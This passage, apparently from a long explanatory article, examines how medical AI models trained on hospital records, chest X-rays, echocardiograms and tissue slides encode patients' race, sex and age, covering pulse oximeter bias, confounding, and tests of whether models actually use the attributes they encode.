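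### Why oximeters read higher on dark skin

A pulse oximeter sends red and infrared light through the finger. Blood that carries more oxygen absorbs less of the red light. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the transmitted light varies slightly with the pulse. The device divides this variation, ΔT, by the average transmitted light, T̄, for each color, and then takes the ratio of the two results:

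R = (ΔT_red / T̄_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T̄_infrared)

A pulse oximeter converts R into oxygen saturation with a formula of the form C₁ − C₂R. Manufacturers find the two constants by comparing R with the saturation measured in volunteers' blood samples.

The divisions don't fully cancel out skin color. If melanin, the pigment in skin, blocked half the light at every red wavelength, ΔT_red and T̄_red would both halve and R would stay the same. But the light-emitting diodes in commercial oximeters emit a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, as Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. The light that gets through dark skin is therefore shifted toward longer wavelengths. For red light, this shift reduces the difference in absorption between blood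 with and without oxygen, so R comes out too low and the saturation too high.

About 85 percent of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so the calibration constants suit light skin best. Calibrating on people with dark skin would reverse the problem, making readings too low for people with light skin. *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement* (Blaney and Fantini, 2026) supports this account with a simulation. The correct calibration depended on melanin when the simulated oximeter used broad-band diodes, but not when it used single-wavelength lasers.

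Many studies of pulse oximeter error have used recorded race as a stand-in for skin color. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin color itself with a spectrophotometer in 903 patients in English intensive-care units. They tested five fingertip oximeters that the health service had supplied for home use. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

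This small shift matters near a treatment threshold. When true saturation was 92 percent or lower, the devices read above 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of measurements on dark skin, compared with 1.2 to 26.9 percent on light skin, depending on the device model. The study did not compare these cheap devices with hospital monitors, which may perform better.

A single oximeter error would be a poor clue to race. Benner and colleagues cite pooled results in which oximeters read 1.16 points too high on average for Black patients and 0.44 points too high for White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. If the errors are normally distributed, one error from each patient separates the groups with an AUC of 0.55. But an intensive-care patient has dozens of readings a day. Averaging them cancels some of the random error but not the shift caused by skin color, which probably helps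 explain how Velichkovska and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.72 using daily summaries.

### How small differences add up

Many weak signals can also combine across different measurements. Suppose a signal is normally distributed with the same spread in two groups, and the group averages lie *d* standard deviations apart. If we draw one patient from each group, the difference between their values has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

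AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For *d* = 0.4, the AUC is 0.61. A real gap can be smaller. In Velichkovska and colleagues' matched groups, the median diastolic pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) from the arterial line was 61 for Black patients and 58 for White patients. Given the spread of the readings, this is a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.57.

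Now take *k* such signals, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and add them up. The gap between the groups grows to *kd*. If the signals are independent within each group, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √k. The groups are then *kd*/√k, or *d*√k, standard deviations apart. If every pair of signals has a correlation of ρ, the sum varies more and the separation is smaller:

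D = d √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

| Number of signals (d = 0.4) | AUC if independent | AUC if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Vital signs and blood tests are correlated because one illness can disturb many of them, so the middle column is too optimistic for hospital records. Still, about 12 independent signals with *d* = 0.4 would be enough to match the AUC of 0.833 that Liao and colleagues' classifier reached with 108 variables.

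Two correlated measurements can reveal more about race together than separately. An arterial oxygen reading that is the same on average in both groups reveals nothing about race by itself. But subtracting it from the oximeter reading removes the patient's true oxygen level and leaves the device's error, which can differ by race. In Velichkovska and colleagues' data, however, the AUC was 0.72 with or without the arterial readings.

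A developer who tries to blind a model to a patient attribute gains little by deleting the column that seems most revealing. If 20 independent signals together predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.90, removing one lowers the AUC to 0.89.

### Who gets measured, and how often

Staff decide how often to take a temperature or order a blood test, and the record reflects those decisions. METRE flags each value as measured or estimated, which passes information about those decisions to a network.

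In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) counted the readings of 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III during their first 24 hours in intensive care. They adjusted the counts for severity of illness and for demographic factors such as age, sex, insurance and language.

| Readings in 24 hours, adjusted | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.22 | 32.79 |
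| Oxygen saturation | 30.64 | 28.83 |
| Temperature | 11.70 | 9.65 |

Hispanic patients had 32.39 blood-pressure readings. Black patients spent 3.09 hours without a recorded oxygen reading, compared with 2.60 hours for White patients. Differences by age depended on the kind of measurement. Staff took the temperature of patients aged 65 or over 12.2 times, compared with 9.7 times for patients aged 18 to 30, but ordered fewer laboratory tests for older patients. Men had about one more temperature reading than women.

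These differences are statistically clear, yet Velichkovska and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.57 from measurement frequency. Both findings can hold because, with thousands of patients, researchers can detect differences that are nearly useless for guessing one person's race. Shi and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that the number of blood-pressure readings varies between patients with a standard deviation of about 14. A gap of 1.4 readings is therefore about a tenth of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.53. Even the larger gap in temperature readings gives only about 0.56.

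Nurses check vital signs on a routine schedule, but a doctor has to order laboratory tests, so these might reveal more about a patient's race. Chang and colleagues compared testing in two emergency departments, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan, after matching Black and White patients exactly on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. In Boston, 63.0 percent of White patients and 61.3 percent of Black patients had a complete blood count. The gap was 9.1 percentage points before matching. White patients were slightly more likely to have a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood (10.3 against 9.5 percent). Black patients were more likely to have a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage (19.3 against 17.2 percent). Results in Ann Arbor were similar.

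For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, so whether troponin was ordered gives an AUC of 0.51 when used alone. A network would need many such differences to learn much about race from testing decisions.

Black patients get some tests more often than White patients, and a classifier can use a difference in either direction to predict race. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) studied tests for lactate, a blood marker of sepsis severity, in 15,601 MIMIC-IV patients. After adjustment, the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 1.19 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). Hispanic and Asian patients did not clearly differ from White patients. Women were as likely as men to have the first test, but staff measured their lactate 6 percent less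 often over the whole stay. *Moving beyond the empty cell* cites an analysis of MIMIC-IV in which, after adjustment for illness, staff measured blood sugar 6 percent more often in Black patients and 11 percent more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients.

None of these studies establishes why staff measured some patients more often. The type of admission may explain part of the difference. In Pradhan and colleagues' cohort, patients with planned admissions had their lactate measured 70 percent more often than others, and 20 percent of White patients had planned admissions, compared with 11 percent of non-White patients. Shi and colleagues adjusted for severity but not for diagnosis, so the gaps they found in vital signs may partly reflect differences in diagnosis between the groups.

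### Keeping, correcting or ignoring the signal

The information about race, sex and age in a record comes from physiology, disease prevalence, device error and unequal care. Whether a model should use a signal depends on which of these produced it.

Signals that come from physiological differences are worth keeping. Men have more muscle than women on average and therefore produce more creatinine, so the same creatinine reading can mean worse kidney function in a woman. A model that could not distinguish women from men would judge her kidney function less accurately. Age affects the body at least as much as sex does. It is harder to find signals of race that clearly come from physiological differences, because recorded race is a social category. A group's higher average blood pressure, for example, may reflect long-standing illness, living conditions or earlier treatment.

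Differences in how common a disease is should usually stay as well. In Pradhan and colleagues' cohort, 14.2 percent of non-White patients and 9.0 percent of White patients received renal replacement therapy. Liao and colleagues include the continuous form of this therapy among their inputs. A model that ignored the treatment to hide race would lose one of the clearest signs that a patient is very ill. But a diagnosis requires a test, and Chang and colleagues found that Black patients have fewer blood cultures, so their records may contain fewer serious infections than they had. Developers often count untested patients as healthy, and a model trained on such labels may underestimate Black patients' risk.

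Hiding race from the model does not correct device error. Benner and colleagues calculate that when an oximeter reads 94 percent, true saturation is below 88 percent in about 14 percent of Black patients and 7 percent of White patients. A model given only the reading treats these patients alike, although the Black patients are in more danger. Adding recorded race to the inputs would be a crude remedy, since skin color varies widely within each racial category. Measuring skin color or improving the oximeter would be better. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the bias was no longer evident with a laser device.

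Regulation is moving slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out stricter tests in a non-binding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would allow a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones, at the upper end of what they observed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the draft is only a second-tier priority for the agency's 2027 fiscal year. Even a perfect new oximeter would not correct the errors already in MIMIC and eICU, and researchers will go on training models on that data.

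An oximeter's error could also affect treatment, and so enter a model through the treatment columns. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how care in MIMIC-IV and eICU would change if Black patients had the oxygen measurements of comparable White patients. They found almost no effect on whether staff put a patient on an invasive ventilator. The effect on how long patients were ventilated was larger, though its size differed between the databases.

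Signals of unequal care are the best candidates for a model to ignore, but they can also contain useful evidence, because nurses check a patient more often when they are worried. Shi and colleagues predicted death within 12 hours with an AUC of 0.76 from measurement patterns alone. However, adding the patterns to the measured values raised the AUC only from 0.85 to 0.86, which is within the margin of error. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records (2025)* warns that the patterns can become uninformative when hospital policy changes, for example when a new rule requires nurses to tick a box at every routine check. There is therefore a fair case for leaving the counts out of a model that already has the measured values. Leaving out METRE's flags is riskier, because the network could then no longer distinguish real readings from estimates. Unequal care can also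 leave traces outside the measurements, for instance in nursing notes, from which classifiers can predict race even after redaction.

One signal often has several sources. Staff may measure blood sugar more often in Hispanic patients because more of them have diabetes that the adjustment failed to capture, or because staff overestimate their risk. A probe's AUC doesn't distinguish these explanations. A developer who removes everything that predicts race from a representation may therefore discard signs of kidney failure along with the oximeter's error.

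## The same test on medical images and tissue slides

Studies of medical images help separate these explanations. Some compared patients with similar diagnoses, one deliberately changed the mix of patients, and another had doctors attempt the same task. The main concern is *confounding*, meaning that a network may predict race by recognizing something else that differs between the groups, such as age, illness or how staff took the picture.

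### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). They trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays alone, using three large collections, one of them from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. The AUCs for Asian, Black and White patients were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other two. The AUCs for chest CT scans were 0.96 in one collection and 0.87 and 0.90 in two others, and the AUC for mammograms was 0.81.

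An AUC of 0.98 means far more accurate predictions about an individual than the 0.81 that Liao and colleagues found in records. If scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier example, a threshold that correctly identifies 80 percent of Black patients also wrongly labels about 2 percent of other patients as Black, compared with 34 percent at an AUC of 0.81.

However, these networks were trained directly on race labels, so their AUCs are comparable to those of Liao and colleagues' raw-data classifier, not to those of a probe. An earlier preprint of the work, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), does include a probe. The team trained a network to detect disease in the Boston X-rays, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. A network of the same type trained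 directly on race reached 0.95 for Black patients, so the probe recovered about 80 percent of that network's margin above chance. For race in hospital records, the figure for the best network was 93 percent, though with a more flexible probe.

Gichoya and colleagues say that human experts are generally thought unable to do this task, but they did not test any. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience in chest imaging, to identify patients' sex, age and race from 480 Boston chest X-rays balanced by those attributes. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. A linear probe on CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays and their written reports, reached an AUC of 0.92 for women, 0.94 for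 patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients.

The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it learned from labeled examples and the radiologists had no practice. Still, a radiologist who checks a model's diagnosis against the X-ray is unlikely to notice if the patient's race influenced the diagnosis.

### Body size, bone and disease

Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible confounders by predicting race from each one without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size combined reached only 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image network still scored 0.91 to 0.95.

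They also altered the images. Dense bone appears bright on an X-ray, so they capped the brightness of the brightest pixels, and the AUC for Black patients in Boston stayed at 0.96. Removing any one ninth of the image made little difference. When they filtered out everything except fine texture, the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays.

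These tests make it unlikely that any single factor explains the result, but they are less conclusive about a combination of factors. A diagnosis label records only whether a disease is present, while the X-ray also shows how severe it is and what else has changed in the chest. Many such weak signals could add up, as the previous section showed for vital signs. In the researchers' own results, the AUC fell to 0.75 after training on Boston data with an equal distribution of diseases, which is one sign of such a combined effect. Balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

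### How staff took the picture

In a frontal chest X-ray, the beam can pass from front to back or from back to front. Staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9 percent of White patients' images and 68.9 percent of Black patients' images were front-to-back. By the rule for yes-or-no signals, that difference alone gives an AUC of only 0.535. But the view also affects how other structures appear. The same study identified the position of the collarbones as a possible cue to race, and that position depends partly on posture and beam angle.

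*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders. It used a program to describe differences between the X-rays that a classifier most confidently labeled White and those it most confidently labeled Asian. This is a good way to find candidate confounders, but a visible difference between two sets of images doesn't prove that the classifier relied on it.

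A study with stricter controls gives more direct evidence. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose disease from the Boston X-rays, using only frontal views and one image per patient. They also randomly rotated and flipped the training images, which earlier work had found to reduce demographic shortcuts. They then froze the network and probed it for race on a test set with equal numbers of cases of each disease from four racial groups. The probe's AUC was 0.639 on this set and 0.623 on X-rays from Stanford.

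That is far below the 0.80 to 0.86 in the 2021 preprint, although both teams used the same type of network and data from the same hospital. Confounding probably explains some of the difference, but Sutariya and Petersen also included Hispanic patients, whom the earlier team had left out, and trained on far fewer images. Their result concerns what a diagnostic network retains, so it does not contradict the AUC of 0.98 for networks trained to predict race directly.

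### Predicting race from ultrasound of the heart

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, obtained much weaker results for race. They trained networks on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The AUC for sex was 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. Age predictions were typically off by about 7 years at Stanford and 9 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

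Duffy and colleagues conclude that race prediction did not generalize well, but the AUC for sex fell just as far between the hospitals. The clearer difference is that race was hard to predict in the first place.

To test whether a network could infer race through sex, the team built equal-sized training sets that varied in how strongly the two were linked. At one extreme, half of the White patients and half of the non-White patients were men. At the other, all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women. They did the same with age, split at 65. The AUC for race rose from as low as 0.53 to 0.85 as the link grew stronger. In the reverse experiment, changing the racial mix hardly affected the prediction of sex or age, whose AUCs stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

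A short calculation explains the rise. Suppose a network recognizes men with an AUC of *A* and knows nothing else about race. Let *p* be the share of men among White patients and *q* the share among non-White patients, in the test data as well as in training. If the network treats "male" as a sign of being White, it ranks a White man above a non-White woman with probability *A*, and a White woman above a non-White man with probability 1 − *A*. For two patients of the same sex, it can only guess. Averaging over all pairs gives

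AUC for race = 0.5 + (p − q)(A − 0.5)

With *A* = 0.84, the network scores 0.50 if both groups have the same share of men, 0.70 if the shares are 80 and 20 percent, and 0.84 if all the White patients are men and all the other patients are women. It can therefore appear to detect race quite well when it detects only sex.

But the actual sex imbalance at Cedars-Sinai was small. Men made up 58.5 percent of the White patients and 54.1 percent of the Black patients, which by this formula gives an AUC of about 0.515. Consistent with this, matching the training data on sex lowered the AUC for White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57. The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high AUC for race, but sex cannot have been the main confounder at this hospital.

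Differences in illness are a more likely explanation. Chronic kidney disease appeared in 41 percent of the Black patients' records and 25 percent of the White patients' records, and high blood pressure appeared in 71 percent and 60 percent. A simple regression using only such comorbidities distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai video networks did. Signs of disease may therefore be enough to explain the networks' performance.

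In the X-ray study, disease labels predicted race about equally well, with an AUC of up to 0.61. The two teams reached different conclusions because the X-ray networks scored around 0.98, which known illnesses cannot explain, while the heart networks scored about the same as predictions based on the illnesses.

A confounded signal can still cause harm. A model that infers race from kidney disease and age may treat racial groups differently, and the effect may change when another hospital adopts the model, because the link between race and illness varies from place to place. Confounding also matters when interpreting the results. Duffy and colleagues warn that uncritical reports of race prediction could spread the false idea that races are biologically distinct.

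### Tissue from 25 organs

Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study so far, *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*. They analyzed 1.3 million stained tissue slides from 25 organs, taken from 257,322 patients in the Mount Sinai health system in New York. They divided each slide into small tiles and used a frozen foundation model to turn each tile into 384 numbers. For each organ, they trained a second network to combine the tiles and predict sex, one of six age groups or one of five race categories. This second network is a probe, but it is much more flexible than a weighted sum.

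| | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC across organs | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Lowest organ | 0.594 (pancreas) | 0.545 (pancreas) | 0.526 (pancreas) |
| Highest organ | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.882 (breast) | 0.793 (skin) |
| Mean after balancing groups in training | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Mean among patients with similar diagnoses | 0.818 | 0.711 | 0.650 |

(The averages for sex leave out six organs, such as the prostate and uterus, for which the prediction would be trivial or nearly so.)

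The differences between organs are hard to interpret because sample sizes vary so much. The pancreas had the lowest AUC for all three attributes, but its slides came from only 814 patients, compared with 39,205 for the stomach. The AUC for the pancreas might be higher with a larger sample.

To control for diagnosis, Chen and colleagues converted the text of each diagnosis into a list of numbers and grouped similar diagnoses within each organ. They calculated the AUC only from pairs of patients in the same group, so that ranking one group of diseases above another could not raise the probe's score. This lowered the mean AUC for race by only 0.012. In skin, it fell from 0.793 to 0.762. But the groups are broad. All breast diagnoses fell into ten groups, and patients in the same group may still differ in the stage of their disease or in why a doctor took the sample.

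In another control, each training example combined one patient from every demographic group, all with similar diagnoses. The mean AUC for race fell to 0.594. Most of the drop came from training on combined patients, since the AUC was 0.607 when the team combined them without regard to diagnosis. Matching on diagnosis accounted for only 0.013 of the drop.

In skin, the AUC for race was still 0.728 after this control. Melanin is a plausible source, and earlier work by the same group pointed to the outer layer of the skin. Doctors may also take skin samples for different reasons in different groups. Chen and colleagues did not establish which explanation is right. All their slides came from one health system, so it is unknown how well their probes would work elsewhere.

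### Age and sex in healthy people and brain scans

Networks can recognize age and sex without relying on signs of disease. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* studied chest X-rays of 47,060 healthy adults. The AUC for sex was above 0.99, and the average error in age was 2.1 years. Predicting age in years is more informative than Liao and colleagues' two-way split, but the healthy adults were mostly young or middle-aged, and the result may not hold for hospital patients.

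In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict recorded sex from the brain-scan features of five frozen networks. The best network gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) of 90.9 percent in one collection of 150 people and 95.5 percent in another of 69. But when they trained the probe on one collection and tested it on the other, balanced accuracy for the same network fell to 50 percent in one direction and 64 percent in the other. For another network, trained to outline organs, balanced accuracy was about 80 percent in both directions.

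A new probe recovered sex from the second collection, so the information was there even though the original probe had fallen to 50 percent. Software had already removed the skull from the scans in only one of the two collections. Such differences can shift the representations so that the original probe's dividing line no longer separates women from men.

### Controls missing from the record studies

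Across these studies, networks could recover sex and age from most kinds of image, often very accurately. The results for race varied much more, from near chance in the pancreas to almost perfect in chest X-rays, so they can't be used to predict how much of this information a network trained on hospital records will retain. Only tests on records can show that. Liao and colleagues have already run such tests and, unlike the Mount Sinai study, included patients from other hospitals.

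However, they did not report how well age, sex and comorbidities alone predict race, though they had the labels to test this with a simple regression. If the regression scored close to their best probe's 0.81, those variables could explain most of the result. If it scored about 0.65, as a similar combination did in the X-ray study, the networks would have to be using something else, such as finer signs of illness or the oximeter's error.

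Comparing patients with the same diagnosis would be almost as easy, because researchers could score the existing probes again without retraining them. Velichkovska and colleagues did not probe a network, but their results for matched patients suggest that some of the signal would remain.

Duffy and colleagues' experiment would take more work because it requires training new networks on different mixes of patients, but it would show whether the information about race apparently present in a mortality network depends on, say, the younger age of Black patients in Boston. The record studies also lack a baseline. One could be based on Glocker and colleagues' work on X-rays, which used a network trained on everyday photographs.

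Neither Liao and colleagues nor Thakur and colleagues compared their probes with doctors. It is unknown whether an intensive-care doctor could guess race from 48 hours of measurements better than chance, or whether a clinician reviewing a model's inputs could notice that they reveal race.

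## Tests of whether a model uses the attribute it encodes

A probe can show that a mortality network's representation encodes patients' race, but not that race affects the predicted risk of death. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. They compare it to a diagnostic test that catches every case of a disease but may also flag any number of healthy people. Most tests that go beyond probing involve chest X-rays or clinical text.

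### Encoded but unused

Glocker and colleagues distinguish three situations. A representation with only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, is enough to illustrate them.

- Separate features: the risk of death depends only on h₁, and only h₂ differs between women and men. A network trained to predict death has no reason to keep h₂, so a probe for sex fails.
- Shared features with different weights: the average woman has the values (1, −1) and the average man (−1, 1). The final layer scores risk as h₁ + h₂, which is 0 for both. A probe can compute h₁ − h₂ instead, which is 2 for the woman and −2 for the man, so it recovers sex from the same two numbers.
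- Shared features with correlated outputs: the average woman has the values (1, 0.5) and the average man (−1, −0.5). Now h₁ + h₂ is 1.5 for her and −1.5 for him, and the network cannot score risk without partly sorting patients by sex.

The probe succeeds whenever the features are shared, whether or not the risk score differs by sex, so even a perfect probe AUC doesn't show whether the model uses sex.

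The same reasoning applies to a larger network. Let **δ** be the difference between the average representations of two groups, and let **w** be the weights with which the final layer computes its score. The groups' average scores then differ by

**w** · **δ** = |**w**| |**δ**| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. A linear probe succeeds if **δ** is long compared with the spread of patients within each group, but the effect on the score also depends on the angle. Two random directions in a space of 512 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size (1/√512), so a network could encode race clearly and hardly use it. However, training does not pick directions at random. If race is associated with the outcome in the training data, **w** will tend to point partly along **δ**.

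An attribute that one model encodes but does not use may still cause problems later. A developer who reuses the representation for another task trains new weights, and those weights may point along **δ**.

### Probes on networks that never saw an X-ray

The record studies lacked a baseline, and Glocker and colleagues' results show why one matters. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions on the Stanford chest X-rays, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race. They then froze three other networks and trained a new final layer on each to predict race: one network trained only on White patients' X-rays, one trained on everyday photographs, and one with random weights.

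| Frozen network | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The features of a network trained only on photographs predicted race as well as the diagnostic network's features did, although the photograph-trained network cannot have learned any link between race and disease. For sex, the AUC was above 0.90 whether the network was trained on photographs or X-rays. Training on disease therefore added almost nothing to the information about race and sex in a general-purpose image network's features.

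This undermines the idea that a diagnostic network encodes race because race helped it to diagnose. But the final layer still receives the information and may use it.

### Gaps that vanished and gaps that stayed

A model's error rates may differ by race because the model uses race, or because one group is younger or has different illnesses. To separate these explanations, Glocker and colleagues resampled the X-rays in their test sets with replacement so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

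They set each model's threshold so that its overall false positive rate was 20 percent. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a sick patient the model classifies as healthy, an error known as *underdiagnosis*. The table gives the true positive rate for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

| | White | Black | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positives, Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
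| "No finding", false positives, Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusion, true positives, Stanford | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Effusion, true positives, Boston | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

The gap for "no finding" vanished at Stanford and nearly vanished in Boston, so it probably came mostly from differences in age and illness. Networks trained at Stanford and in Boston also had the same false positive rates on the Boston X-rays (19 percent for White patients and 25 percent for Black patients), which supports this explanation because their training sets differed greatly. Only 10 percent of Black patients' X-rays at Stanford had no finding, compared with 38 percent in Boston.

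The gap for effusion stayed at five or six points in both collections, so the mix of patients does not explain it. The gap may exist because race influenced the prediction or because the labels contain errors. If doctors or the labeling software missed effusions more often in one group, the resampled test set would contain the same mistakes.

Resampling helps explain a gap but does not remove it. Whatever the cause, sick Black patients in Boston were more likely than sick White patients to be wrongly classified as healthy.

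Glocker and colleagues also trained a *multitask* network to predict disease, sex and race from one shared representation. If race and sex were informative about disease, the extra labels might have improved diagnosis, but the AUC for either disease label changed by no more than about 0.01. One objection is that the ordinary diagnostic network may already have recognized race and sex well enough to benefit. The researchers reply that a probe on that network would then predict race and sex about as well as the multitask network, whereas the probe's AUC was lower by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. This reply is only partly convincing, because a diagnostic network needs to keep only the information about race and sex that helps with diagnosis.

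Glocker and colleagues also looked for the directions along which the multitask network's features varied most. The first direction mostly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth mainly race. This resembles the case where tasks share features but weight them differently. In the ordinary network, they saw no obvious pattern by race or sex, though younger patients clustered with "no finding". Using statistical tests, they still detected a shift in Black patients' scores for effusion. They conclude that they found no strong evidence that the network used the attributes it encoded, but may have missed weak effects.

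Their error rates give slight evidence of such an effect. In Boston, the ordinary network detected 79 percent of effusions in Black patients and 84 percent in White patients, while the multitask network detected 74 percent and 86 percent. The multitask network, which encoded race more strongly, therefore had the larger gap, although its AUC was no different. The comparison involves only two networks, so part of the change may be due to chance differences in training.

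### Encoding and fairness across many networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. For each network, they measured how well a linear probe recovered the attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. They were concerned with *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data without being a medical reason for it.

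Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age with "no finding", 0.81 for age with an enlarged heart, 0.71 for race with effusion, and 0.59 for sex with a collapsed lung. Encoding therefore accounts for between 35 and 67 percent of the variation in gaps (the square of each correlation). The reported p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from roughly 24 to 34 networks.

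These correlations make it unlikely that encoding and fairness are unrelated, but they do not establish that encoding causes the gaps. The networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that makes a network retain more detail of every kind could also widen the gaps in some other way. Age is especially hard to interpret, because a network that recognizes an enlarged heart must respond to features that are more common in old people.

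Changing the training method gives somewhat better evidence. With ordinary training, the rate at which networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Some networks trained to hide age, or to do well in the worst-served group, closed most of that gap while keeping a similar AUC. But each method changes the whole network, so its effect on fairness may not come from removing information about age. However, for "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

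A network's fairness in Boston was a poor predictor of its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Across 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (effusion and age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung, with sex and race combined). It was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in another three. A network trained at Stanford had almost the same false positive rate for "no finding" in women and men there, but on the Boston X-rays the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

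In 42 comparisons, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. We would expect this if networks use the attributes they encode, because the link between an attribute and a disease varies between hospitals, but this evidence is indirect.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes an experiment, called *shortcut testing*, in which researchers deliberately vary how strongly a model encodes the attribute, from not at all to very strongly, and confirm the change with a probe. If the fairness measures move consistently with the encoding, the model is taking a shortcut. Unlike a simple comparison of error rates, the method allows for the possibility that part of the difference between groups is biological. However,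 each level of encoding requires training a new network, so the results apply to a family of models and not to one finished model that a hospital might buy.

### Removing the attribute from a frozen model

Researchers can test a finished model by removing the trace of an attribute from its representation and seeing what changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* for 24 attributes of patients in the Boston collection, including 20 comorbidities from the linked hospital records. They used six foundation models that had not been trained on those X-rays. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the representation from the attribute, subtracted the predicted part, and trained a new classifier on the remainder. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the subtraction brings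 the averages of the two groups together, so **δ** becomes approximately zero.

A probe's AUC for an attribute was a poor predictor of how much diagnosis depended on that attribute. Sex had a probe AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by less than 0.001. Race had a probe AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure had a lower probe AUC, 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop of any attribute, 0.018. Removing age caused a drop of 0.012. The drop was largest for attributes strongly associated with the condition the classifier had to find, and the strength of that association explained about half of the variation.

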